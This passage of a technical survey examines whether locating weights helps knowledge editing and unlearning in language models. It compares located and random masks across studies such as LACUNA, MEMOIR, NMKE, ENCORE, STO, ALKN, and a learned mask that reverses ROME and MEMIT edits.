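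The other 19 heads did not do as well, so location matters when an edit is confined to a single head, but the classifiers failed to identify the good locations. The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model cannot do well by refusing to answer, but it does not measure harm to unrelated behaviour.

Random-mask controls for sparse edits have the same problem. If an editor fits the new values to its own mask and then applies them through a random one, the random mask will look worse than it is. The values need to be trained separately for each mask, preferably with a separate learning rate.

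### Forgetting facts whose location is known

Located weights might also do no better than random ones because the locating methods are inaccurate. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, distinguished the two possibilities by training facts into weights they had chosen. They studied unlearning, which trains a model to lose certain facts while keeping the rest. They treated each column of the MLP matrix $W$, the vector that one entry of the key adds to the output, as one unit.

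The facts came from TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, of which the model had to forget 10%. Lee and colleagues first compared three published locating methods with random selection, allowing each to change 10% of the columns. They varied the strength of unlearning and measured the area under the curve of retention against forgetting, so a higher score means a better trade-off. Random selection scored higher than all three methods on both models tested. It scored 0.529 on LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct, where the methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525, and 0.582 on OLMo2-7B-Instruct, where they scored between 0.508 and 0.542.

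The controlled experiment had three steps:

1. Train all the model's weights on the answers it should keep.
2. Choose a random 10% of the columns, and train only those on the answers it should later forget.
3. Unlearn those answers by changing either the same columns or a different random 10%.

They repeated this with four unlearning methods, which range from lowering the probability of the old answers (WGA) to scrambling the model's internal vectors (RMU). The table gives the average scores over five random seeds:

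| Unlearning method | LLaMA, true columns | LLaMA, other columns | OLMo, true columns | OLMo, other columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Knowing the true location made no detectable difference. The averages differed by at most 0.007, and the true columns did better in only four of the eight comparisons. A second measure, which compares forgetting at a fixed level of retained ability, also showed no significant differences.

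All four methods train on a loss that doesn't specify what the chosen columns should produce, so they might not benefit from a good location. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the MLP outputs at every layer to match those of the model from step 1, which had not yet seen the answers to forget. Changing the other columns reproduced these outputs about as well as changing the true columns.

One likely reason is that step 1 trained every weight on the answers to keep. The true columns therefore also helped produce those answers, so confining the changes to them gave the retained facts no special protection. Neither score measures whether further training would bring the forgotten answers back, which is where the evidence for localisation is strongest.

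### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the type of localisation matters. They build on earlier work that divides factual recall into two stages. In the first, MLP layers look up information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, and add it to the subject's vector. In the second, later components extract the relevant part and turn it into an answer.

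Methods such as causal tracing rank components by their effect on the output. Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour the extraction stage, which many facts share. An edit there might change the answer to one form of a question but leave the old information available to other forms.

To find the lookup stage, they trained linear classifiers, or probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the model's vectors after each layer. They selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so on that dataset they first found the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

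They then fine-tuned only the selected components of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The lookup, output-based and random selections contained equal numbers of weights. The loss also included other facts and ordinary text as control inputs.

In one test, researchers changed the sports that models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. On multiple-choice questions about these athletes, models with edited lookup layers gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. On CounterFact, lookup edits also carried over best to multiple-choice questions and paraphrases, and did slightly less damage to neighbouring facts. The advantage was small when researchers changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or football player to golf.

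Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits located by causal tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. This result comes from a single task, because on the others relearning was too easy or too hard regardless of where the edit was.

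The probes gave weaker evidence. After output-based edits, probes could still decode the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy. But Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers, and an edit to later layers can't change the vectors in earlier ones.

Guo and colleagues also trained masks that delete weights within each set of selected components. Masks that could select from the whole model deleted a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights, and so did masks restricted to the output-based selections. A mask trained on answers in one format may therefore select mainly extraction weights. An L0 penalty could make this more likely, since changing a few shared weights may be enough to change many answers. Training the mask on several question formats might help, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

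These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who found that the choice of layer matters a great deal and that tracing each fact separately adds almost nothing. Choosing lookup layers is also a choice of layer, and it helped most clearly on new question formats and under retraining, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly measured success on the edited prompt.

### Personal data in known weights

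*LACUNA* tests unlearning on information whose location in the model is known down to individual weights. The researchers continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group a random mask that did not overlap with the others. A group's data could change only the weights in its mask, while ordinary text could change all the model's weights. Each mask covered 5% of the weights outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers.

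Unlearning methods then had to remove data from three of the groups and keep data from the other three. Localisation precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forgotten groups' masks gets a higher score than a randomly chosen weight outside them. The scores reflect how much unlearning changed each weight or reversed its earlier change. For each method, the researchers used whichever score gave the best result.

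On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, reached only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. A simple method that lowers the probability of the answers to forget while continuing to train on those to keep reached 0.915 when given the true mask. Whether it forgot the right things matters more than its high precision, which is expected because it could not change any weight outside the mask.

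The table shows the percentage of answer tokens that the smaller model still reproduced after unlearning, first for the people to forget and then for those to keep:

| Method | Email address | Phone number | Birth city | Driver's licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 / 58.8 | 39.4 / 68.3 | 56.6 / 85.1 | 64.9 / 81.7 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 / 98.0 | 1.5 / 98.8 | 0.0 / 100 | 0.0 / 96.9 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 / 100 | 1.7 / 100 | 6.8 / 72.7 | 0.9 / 100 |
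| Simple method with the true mask | 1.6 / 100 | 6.3 / 100 | 0.0 / 100 | 0.1 / 100 |

Only the method with the true mask forgot nearly everything it was meant to forget and kept everything else in all four columns. On phone numbers, though, MemFlex and SimNPO forgot slightly more without the true mask.

The researchers also tried to recover the forgotten data by fine-tuning the models on details of other people. They counted how many of 100 forgotten profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. The method with the true mask leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO resisted the attack equally well on phone numbers and driver's licences, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

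The difference from Lee and colleagues' result may come from how each study stored the information to keep. In *LACUNA*, the people whose details the model should retain have their own masks, so unlearning through the true mask can't undo the changes that stored those details. It may still harm answers about these people if those answers also depend on the weights it changes. Lee and colleagues had trained the facts to keep into every weight, so editing only the true columns could still undo part of that training.

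*LACUNA*'s comparison also lacks a random-mask control. The method with the true mask differs from the others in its training objective, how many weights it can change, and which weights those are. Training with the same objective but random masks of the same density would show how much the true location contributes.

### From confined facts to ordinary models

In both experiments, the researchers confined the information to a set of weights that the unlearning method was supposed to find. Ordinary pre-training doesn't confine a fact to any set of weights, and very different masks can suppress the same fact. There may be no single true mask to recover, in which case low precision would not be a failure of the unlearning method.

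Deliberately confining personal data to a mask limited how well the *LACUNA* models memorised it. With masks of 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised the data well enough to be useful. With 5% masks, both did, but they still memorised less than models that could use every weight. Each mask held the details of only 200 people, yet it covered tens of millions of weights. Neither experiment tested the very different case of a mask of a few hundred weights that edits one fact.

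Lee and colleagues used 10% of the columns because this let the model learn the facts roughly as well as training all its weights did. They hoped this choice would make the result more likely to carry over to ordinary training, but say it is still unclear whether the result does.

Some evidence comes from models that nobody had prepared in this way. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched two open models for single parameter vectors that encode a recognisable concept, judging each vector by the words it promotes. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and instead mostly stopped the model from using them. Directly deleting the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

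This supports editing the weights the model uses, at least when the old knowledge must not come back. But the benchmark includes only concepts for which Hong and colleagues could find such a vector, and these are probably the easiest to locate. A fact spread over many vectors could behave more like those in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

*LACUNA* suggests confining a model's memory of sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that a later method can target those weights to remove it. This would solve the problem for new data, but it would not help with facts that a model has already learned.

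### Locations that go out of date

A location computed before training can also become wrong during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B on several tasks and repeatedly measured which connections between components mattered for the task. The components were the separate weight matrices of attention heads and MLPs. They measured drift by adding up how much each connection's effect on the output had changed since the start of training.

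The set of important connections changed substantially, even on tasks the models already did well. It changed much more among connections involving attention than among those involving MLPs. A mask fixed at the start could therefore freeze weights that the task later depends on.

Chen and colleagues tested this by training only the 800 components that seemed most important before training. For comparison, they trained 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, both sets did better than full fine-tuning, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones. Components located in a model that had already been fully fine-tuned did much better.

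The tie with random components is weak evidence of drift, since Lee and colleagues found a similar tie when the true location was known. The improvement from locating components after training is stronger evidence, but the method isn't practical because it requires fine-tuning the whole model first, and the components it finds may reflect a solution the first fine-tuning run had already reached.

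Drift seems to matter less for factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues compared unlearning biological knowledge with unlearning induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The table gives the error rate on the material to forget and the accuracy on a separate question-answering task, where higher is better for both.

| Components changed | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retention |
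|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located before training | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The located components beat the random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention for biology, but by only 0.3 and 0.8 points for induction. Drift was also smaller on biology, in both attention and MLPs. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why locating methods look more successful in research on editing and unlearning, which mostly deals with facts.

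Editing one fact in an MLP may take only a few training steps, so the choice of weights probably has little time to become outdated. The risk is greater for long fine-tuning runs that use a mask chosen at the start, as in TaLoS. Diff pruning can adjust its mask as the weights change, but only until it fixes the gates.

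## Sparse updates in language models over many edits

A model in use would need sequential editing, in which each edit starts from the weights left by the previous one. Each edit must then remain effective after all later ones, and small side effects add up. A mask can help with both problems, but far less than one would expect from its low density.

### How quickly masks collide

If each edit changes a random share $p$ of the weights, a given weight escapes $n$ edits with probability $(1-p)^n$. The share of weights changed at least once is therefore $1-(1-p)^n$:

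| Edits | Density 1% | Density 0.1% | Density 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.2% |

Two random masks of $k$ weights out of $d$ share $k^2/d$ weights on average. In the GPT-2 XL matrix that ROME edits, two 1% masks contain 102,400 weights each and share about 1,024, or 1% of either mask. But 99 later masks together cover 63% of the first one. For 1,000 later masks to cover only about 10% of the first, each edit could change only about 0.01% of the matrix, or roughly 1,100 weights.

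Masks with no overlap soon run out of room. At the 5% density used in *LACUNA*, only 20 of them fit.

Learned masks probably overlap more than random ones, because similar facts tend to depend on the same weights. Bayazit and colleagues' masks for different facts had a 3.6% overlap, although a shared seed may have raised that figure. Three equally sparse random masks would share less than 0.01% of their weights.

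A later edit can still damage an earlier one even if their masks do not overlap. By the first-order argument, the damage depends on how strongly the earlier answer relies on the weights that the later edit changes, and weights outside the earlier mask also help to produce that answer. Separate masks give full protection only if the model uses no weights outside each question's mask to answer that question.

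Side effects on unrelated answers accumulate too. If 100 edits each shift an answer by $s$ in random directions, the total shift is typically about $10s$. If they all shift it in the same direction, the total is $100s$.

### Columns assigned by a fixed rule

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, use a mask that controls reading as well as writing. They leave the MLP matrix $W$ alone and add a second matrix $W_m$ of the same shape, which starts at zero and stores all the edits. For a key $k$, the layer's output becomes

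$$Wk + W_m(m\odot k)$$

Each entry of $m$ switches one column of $W_m$ on or off. Columns that are off get no gradient during an edit and add nothing to the output afterwards.

The mask comes from a fixed rule called TopHash, with no training:

1. Average the key over the tokens of the prompt, and subtract the average key of 100 unrelated prompts.
2. Mark the 4,096 largest of the 14,336 entries.
3. Move every mark to a new position, using a random shuffle that is the same for all prompts.

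Paraphrases have similar keys, so they get similar masks. When a new prompt arrives, the model compares the prompt's mask with the stored masks of all earlier edits. If the closest stored mask shares at least 40% of its columns with the prompt's mask, the model applies that stored mask. Otherwise it switches $W_m$ off.

Each mask covers 29% of the memory's columns, so the masks overlap, although Wang and colleagues describe them as distinct subsets. Two random masks of that size share about 1,170 columns, ten together cover 97% of the matrix, and 1,000 edits use each column 286 times on average.

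The method still works well. These are the scores on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits from zsRE, made one at a time:

| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| MEMOIR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR without matching to stored masks | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| MEMOIR without the shuffle | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Random mask, fixed for each exact prompt | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
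| Random mask, redrawn every time | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

After 15,000 edits, MEMOIR still scored 0.87, 0.78 and 0.98.

The perfect locality comes from the matching step, which switches the masks on or off for each prompt. Without it, locality drops to 0.68, even though the masks are just as sparse. Three other editors that switch their edits on or off for each prompt (GRACE, WISE and DEFER) also had a locality of 1.00.

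Unrelated zsRE questions are easy to tell apart from the edited ones. Wang and colleagues also used RippleEdits, which includes control questions about the edited subject itself. After 100 edits, MEMOIR's specificity on this benchmark was 0.59, compared with 0.46 for AlphaEdit. The researchers did not test general ability, but it should hold up as long as ordinary text does not trigger a stored mask, since the model is otherwise the original one.

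Of the two random masks, the one redrawn every time fails because the model writes an edit to one set of columns and later reads from another. The other, which stays fixed for each prompt, is the fairer control. It retained the edits as well as TopHash did, with a reliability of 0.95, and failed only on paraphrases, which get unrelated masks. Random columns therefore stored edits as well as chosen ones, and the advantage of TopHash's rule is that the model can also retrieve an edit when the question is reworded.

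The shuffle is instructive too. Wang and colleagues say that it spreads edits over more diverse columns, but applying the same shuffle to every mask leaves the number of columns that any two masks share exactly as it was. Its 7-point gain in reliability must have another cause. For edits of a single token, one gradient step for edit $b$ shifts the memory's output for edit $a$ in proportion to

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{both masks}} k_{a,j}\,k_{b,j}$$

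Without the shuffle, the shared columns are mostly those where both keys have large entries, so the products are large and tend to be positive. After the shuffle, the shared columns have entries of ordinary size and mixed sign, so many of the products cancel. Two masks can therefore overlap in as many places as before but interfere much less.

### Neurons scored for each fact

In *Edit Less, Achieve More*, Liu, Sun and colleagues edit the model's own weights. Their method, NMKE, adds a mask to AlphaEdit with one entry per MLP neuron, where each neuron corresponds to a column of $W$. They score a neuron by adding an amplified copy of its output to the vector entering the MLP and measuring how much the log-probability of the target word rises.

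The mask then combines two groups: neurons with positive scores on the most prompts, and neurons with a very high score on at least one prompt. It includes more neurons when the scores are spread more evenly, as measured by their entropy. As in MEMOIR, a rule with preset constants selects the neurons, and no gate is trained.

The masks select between 6,072 and 7,320 of the 14,336 neurons in each of the five edited layers, or 42% to 51%, so they are not very sparse, despite the title.

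The table shows the results on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct with zsRE facts. MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options, so chance is 0.25.

| Edits | Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | AlphaEdit | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 3,000 | NMKE | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 5,000 | AlphaEdit | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
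| 5,000 | NMKE | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

NMKE delays the collapse, but its locality on CounterFact still fell from 0.86 after 10 edits to 0.38 after 2,000.

AlphaEdit did much worse in this test than in Fang and colleagues' own, where its efficacy after 2,000 edits was 98.90%. Fang and colleagues fitted 100 facts with each weight update, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted one. With four facts per update, AlphaEdit's reliability after 2,000 edits rose from 0.32 to 0.68, while NMKE's was 0.90. The results also depend on the model. On GPT-2 XL, the two methods were nearly tied after 2,000 edits, with a locality of 0.65 for NMKE and 0.62 for AlphaEdit.

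In theory, the mask should weaken AlphaEdit's protection, which relies on changes to different weights cancelling out. In the earlier toy example, the change $(c,\ -c/2,\ -c/2)$ had no effect on the output for an input with slopes $(1, 1, 1)$. If a mask removes the third entry, that output shifts by $c/2$. Liu and colleagues apply the mask to the update matrix, which suggests that it comes after the projection and breaks the cancellation. Locality still improved, so some other effect must have outweighed the loss of protection.

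The most likely explanation for NMKE's advantage is that its updates are smaller. In layer 8, the average L2 distance from the original weights was 0.60 with NMKE and 1.29 with AlphaEdit. Randomly zeroing parts of the update, as Cai and Cao did, improved MEMIT's locality no more than shrinking the update did, and NMKE could owe much of its advantage to the same effect. A random mask over the same number of neurons or a scaled-down AlphaEdit update would test this, but the NMKE paper includes neither.

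It does compare the binary mask with a soft one that scales each neuron's update by its score. After 2,000 edits, locality was 0.19 with the soft mask and above 0.7 with the binary one. Leaving some neurons unchanged therefore seems to help, unless the soft mask did worse only because it allowed larger changes.

### Limiting growth without a mask

If size is the main problem, an editor could limit it directly. ENCORE, a method from *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025), does this without a mask.

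The L2 norm of the edited matrices in Llama3-8B grew with every update. After 10,000 edits, it had roughly doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT. Every layer adds its output to the same running vector, so a layer whose weights grow contributes a larger share of the total. Layer 8 originally produced about 1% of the total size of these outputs. After the edits, it produced 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT.

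They also found that editors make new facts too probable. The unedited model assigned an average probability of 0.49 to correct answers about known facts, but MEMIT raised the probability of inserted facts to 0.77, and a batched version of ROME raised it to 0.99.

ENCORE makes two changes to MEMIT:

- The search for the target value stops as soon as the new answer is the most likely next word in every context used for the search.
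- The least-squares problem gets an extra term, $\lambda_n\lVert\hat W - W\rVert_F^2$, which penalises the squared L2 norm of the weight change.

The problem still has a closed-form solution, and every weight in the edited matrices can change. These are the CounterFact scores on Llama3-8B after 10,000 edits, made 100 at a time:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
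| MEMIT | 49.68 | 49.29 | 51.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.67 | 63.44 | 52.90 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.78 | 57.58 | 50.25 |
| MEMIT with the norm penalty | 85.72 | 77.08 | 58.45 |
| ENCORE | 88.77 | 78.19 | 60.07 |

The model's average score on six language tasks, including MMLU, stayed close to its original level throughout. Each of the 100 updates could change every weight in the edited matrices, so updates can collide heavily without ruining a model's general ability.

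The edits did reduce locality. Fang and colleagues measured a neighbourhood score of 89.48 for unedited LLaMA3, so a score of 60.07 after editing means that many answers about neighbouring subjects had changed. Tests of general ability alone would not detect this.

Comparing ENCORE's 10,000 edits with NMKE's 5,000 also overstates the difficulty of ENCORE's test, because ENCORE makes its edits in 100 updates of 100 facts each. The editor solves for all the facts in a batch together, so they cannot overwrite one another in the usual way. Early stopping alone helped AlphaEdit too, raising its efficacy from 72.67 to 88.43, but Gupta and colleagues found that the norm penalty helped AlphaEdit much less than MEMIT.

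### Thinning the target vector

A sparse edit can also start one step earlier, with the layer's target output. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this sparse target optimisation (STO) in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*.

Write MEMIT's update for a single fact as $r v^\top$, where the column $r$ is the wanted change in the layer's output and the row $v^\top$ depends on the fact's key. Multiplying two such updates entry by entry and adding up the products gives a measure of how much they overlap:

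$$\langle\Delta_a,\Delta_b\rangle = (r_a^\top r_b)(v_a^\top v_b)$$

If the columns are perpendicular, the overlap is zero. The editor computes each column separately, so it cannot compare a new column with all the others. STO instead adds an L1 penalty on $r$ to the search, because columns with few large entries should overlap less by chance.

A zero in $r$ leaves a whole row of $W$ unchanged, so an $r$ with many exact zeros would give a sparse weight change. But an L1 penalty trained by ordinary gradient descent rarely gives exact zeros, and Chen and colleagues count entries that are *near* zero. Even with exact zeros, the edits for 2,000 facts would together change practically every row. STO makes the edits less alike but doesn't confine them to a few weights.

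In the main test, the editor inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts in a single batch. One measure of locality was how often the model's most likely next word on control prompts stayed the same:

| Model | Method | Accuracy on edited facts | Same top word on control prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 75.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | STO | 87.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 86.8% | 60.5% |
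| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit with STO | 99.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MEMIT | 92.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | STO | 99.9% | 70.0% |

The advantage over MEMIT grew with batch size, up to 10,000 facts. These scores measure changes on control prompts, not general ability. Because all the edits in a batch are made at once, the test does not show whether they survive later edits.

An L1 penalty shrinks $r$ as well as making it sparser, so the smaller size could again explain the result. The average overlap between two columns, $|r_a^\top r_b|$, fell from 541 to 251, and making every column 32% shorter would have had the same effect. The largest entries of $r$ kept their size while the small ones shrank, and Chen and colleagues report that a stronger L2 penalty made the edits worse, which partly answers this objection. These findings are better evidence for selecting entries than NMKE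 provides, but a control that shrinks randomly chosen entries would be more direct.

### A mask learned during unlearning

Only one of the recent methods, ALKN, trains a mask. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces it to handle a series of requests to remove data from a model. For each request, ALKN fine-tunes the model on the data to forget and then subtracts 0.8 times the resulting change from the weights.

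A mask multiplies the gradient during the fine-tuning. Each weight has a hidden number $m_j$, and the mask selects the weights whose numbers are above a threshold. At every step, the numbers change by the rule

$$m \leftarrow m + \lambda\, G_u\odot G_r - \mu M$$

Here $G_u$ and $G_r$ are the gradients of the loss on the data to forget and the data to keep, and $M$ marks the weights selected for earlier requests. The rule comes from a straight-through gradient. A schedule sets the density, so there is no L0 penalty. The schedule selects all the weights at the start of each request and 30% at the end.

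The term with $M$ directly discourages collisions, unlike an ordinary L0 penalty. But at a density of 30%, three non-overlapping masks use 90% of the weights, so a fourth has to reuse some. Every weight can also change early in each request, before the threshold rises.

The first term appears to have the wrong sign. If both gradients are +1 for a weight, fine-tuning lowers the weight and the subtraction then raises it above its original value, which increases the loss on the data to keep. The gate should therefore close, but the rule opens it. The derivation in the paper's appendix drops a minus sign between two lines. The code may be correct, but the printed rule favours weights whose change harms the knowledge to be kept.

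Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested the method on Phi-1.5, a small language model, with five requests, each to forget four of TOFU's invented authors. Utility, which combines several scores on knowledge the model should keep, was 0.524 before unlearning. The last column measures how closely the model could still reproduce the answers for the fifth request, and a score of about 0.35 counts as forgotten.

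| Method | Utility after 1 request | Utility after 5 requests | Overlap with forgotten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | 0.483 | 0.296 | 0.303 |
| ALKN without the mask | 0.505 | 0.389 | 0.307 |
| ALKN without softened training targets | 0.502 | 0.335 | 0.234 |
| ALKN | 0.513 | 0.453 | 0.331 |

The mask's contribution to utility grew from 0.008 after one request to 0.064 after five, as expected if masks matter more when changes accumulate. The softened targets, which reduce the pressure to forget data the model has already partly forgotten, contributed more. Some of the mask's benefit may come from forgetting slightly less. Without a random mask of the same density as a control, there is no way to tell whether the learned choice of weights mattered. That control would be especially useful here, given the sign of the rule.

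### What a learned mask would have to beat

None of these methods trains its mask with an L0 penalty:

| Method | What it selects | How it selects | Density | Largest run of separate updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMOIR | Columns of an added matrix | Fixed rule | 29% of columns | 15,000, one fact each |
| NMKE | MLP neurons | Fixed rule based on scores | 42–51% of neurons in five layers | 5,000, one fact each |
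| STO | Entries of the target vector | L1 penalty | Not set | One batch |
| ALKN | Single weights | Trained mask, scheduled density | 30% of weights at the end | Seven unlearning requests |
| ENCORE | Nothing | No mask | All weights in the edited matrices | 100, with 100 facts each |

Learning an L0 mask over many edits therefore remains untested, and results from other methods don't suggest an urgent need for it. MEMOIR stored edits equally well in random columns and in chosen ones, and ENCORE preserved general ability without a mask. The clearest room for improvement is in locality on neighbouring facts, which remained poor for both NMKE and ENCORE on CounterFact.

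An L0 penalty could produce much sparser masks than any of these methods use, perhaps close to the 0.01% at which 1,000 random masks leave 90% of the weights untouched. On its own, however, it penalises selecting an unused weight as much as selecting one that 50 earlier edits have changed, so successive edits might keep choosing the same few weights, the ones that most easily change this kind of answer. A larger penalty on weights already in use, as in ALKN, would discourage this. Using earlier edits as control inputs should work better, because a later edit can damage an earlier one even if they share no weights.

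The extra training also has to be fast enough and fit in memory. MEMOIR takes about 11 seconds per edit on one graphics card, and ENCORE about 3 seconds on Llama3-8B. The five matrices that AlphaEdit and NMKE change in that model contain 294 million weights, so one gate per weight would need 4.7 gigabytes of memory during training, and the editor would have to train those gates again for every new fact. One gate per neuron would reduce the number of gates to 71,680, but each open gate would let 4,096 weights change.

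## A learned mask that undoes edits

MEMOIR and NMKE use masks to make edits last, whereas Holmov and colleagues trained a mask to undo them. It deletes weights from an edited matrix so that the model returns to its original answer, and one mask does this for most edits, including many it was never trained on. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without overwriting them, but this explanation is less secure than the reversal itself, which is well supported.

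### Training one mask on thousands of edits

The ROME experiment used 3,000 separate edits from CounterFact, covering ten relations. Each edit started from the original model and produced its own edited matrix $\hat W_i$. A single mask $K$ multiplied each of these matrices elementwise, giving $\hat W_i \odot K$, where a 1 in the mask keeps a weight and a 0 deletes it. Only the mask was trained, and the same mask had to work for thousands of edits. The MEMIT experiment inserted 1,000 facts in one batch and masked only the last edited layer.

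Write $o$ for the old answer and $o^*$ for the new one. The loss has three parts:

$$\beta L_{KL} + \max(0,\; s - 0.10) + \max\big(0,\; 3 - \log P(o) + \log P(o^*)\big)$$

- $L_{KL}$ is the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and masked models, which discourages other changes in behaviour.
- $s$ is the share of the layer's weights that the mask deletes. It adds nothing to the loss until it exceeds 10%.
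- The last part falls to zero once the old answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one, since $e^3 \approx 20$.

The gates are sigmoids, and the cap applies to their soft values during training, so it limits an L1 quantity rather than acting as an L0 penalty. A threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, chosen separately for each model, then makes the mask binary. With a threshold of 0.9, a gate at 0.8 counts as a fifth of a deletion during training but a full deletion afterwards. This is presumably how one mask deleted 15.3% of a layer despite the cap.

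The table shows results on edits outside the training set: 1,700 for ROME and a new batch of 1,000 for MEMIT. An edit counts as reversed if the old answer is again more probable than the new one. The next column is stricter and shows how often the masked model's top word matches the original model's.

| Editor and model | Weights deleted | Edits reversed | Same top word | Perplexity: original / edited / masked |
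|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.80 / 44.51 / 25.68 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.46 / 9.59 / 10.14 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.43 / 8.07 / 7.76 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.80 / 17.90 / 19.00 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.46 / 10.78 / 12.53 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.43 / 7.66 / 7.74 |

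The masks generalised beyond the ten training relations. On 1,000 ROME edits from ten other relations, they reversed 77% in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

The mask repaired much of the severe damage that ROME had done to GPT-2 XL's general predictions. On LLaMA-3.2, however, the mask for MEMIT raised perplexity by a further 16%, to 32% above the original. Holmov and colleagues describe this as no substantial damage, which seems to understate the harm. They also did not test facts about neighbouring subjects, and perplexity can miss much of the damage to those facts.

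### The case for excess attention

Because all layers add to the same running vector, Holmov and colleagues could estimate, for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2, how much each layer's attention and MLP contribute to the score of a given answer.

After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the MLP at the edited layer contributed 4.55 to the new answer's score, compared with 0.13 to the old answer's score in the original model. Attention contributions then spiked in later layers. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer contributed only modestly more than before, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. Later MLPs behaved much as they had for the original facts. The mask removed most of the attention spikes and left most MLP contributions alone.

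They think the edit writes an amplified signal at the subject, later attention layers rely too heavily on that signal, and the old fact stays in place but no longer reaches the output.

The edited LLaMA-3.2 model assigned its new answers an oddly low average probability of about 0.0002, whereas Gupta and colleagues measured 0.75 or more for edited facts in the larger Llama3-8B. Holmov and colleagues may have scored the wrong token for many answers, for instance the version without a leading space.

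The argument also has a gap, because the analysis measures what attention layers add to the answer, and this can grow without any change in where they attend. Suppose a head gives the subject an attention weight of 0.2, and the subject's vector carries a signal of 1 for the new answer. The head passes on 0.2. If an edit raises the signal to 5, the head passes on 1.0 with the same attention weight.

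In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the attention weights and found that some heads attended much more to the edited subject after ROME edits to GPT-J. This drift was associated with giving the inserted answer to questions about the subject's other attributes. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York tends to answer "New York" even when asked about the tower's colour. On such questions, the true answer was more probable than the inserted one in 79.73% of cases before editing and 11.94% after. Restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers lowered the probability of the inserted answer by 54.0% on one set of test prompts and 89.6% on another.

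Excess attention causes side effects, but edits may not depend on it. Wang and colleagues added a penalty on attention drift while ROME searched for its new value. The score on other attributes rose to 27.75%, and edit success barely changed, from 99.88% to 99.76%. Success on paraphrases fell a little more, from 99.58% to 96.36%. The penalty applies only to heads whose attention exceeds a limit, so some drift probably remained, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that excess attention makes edits work.

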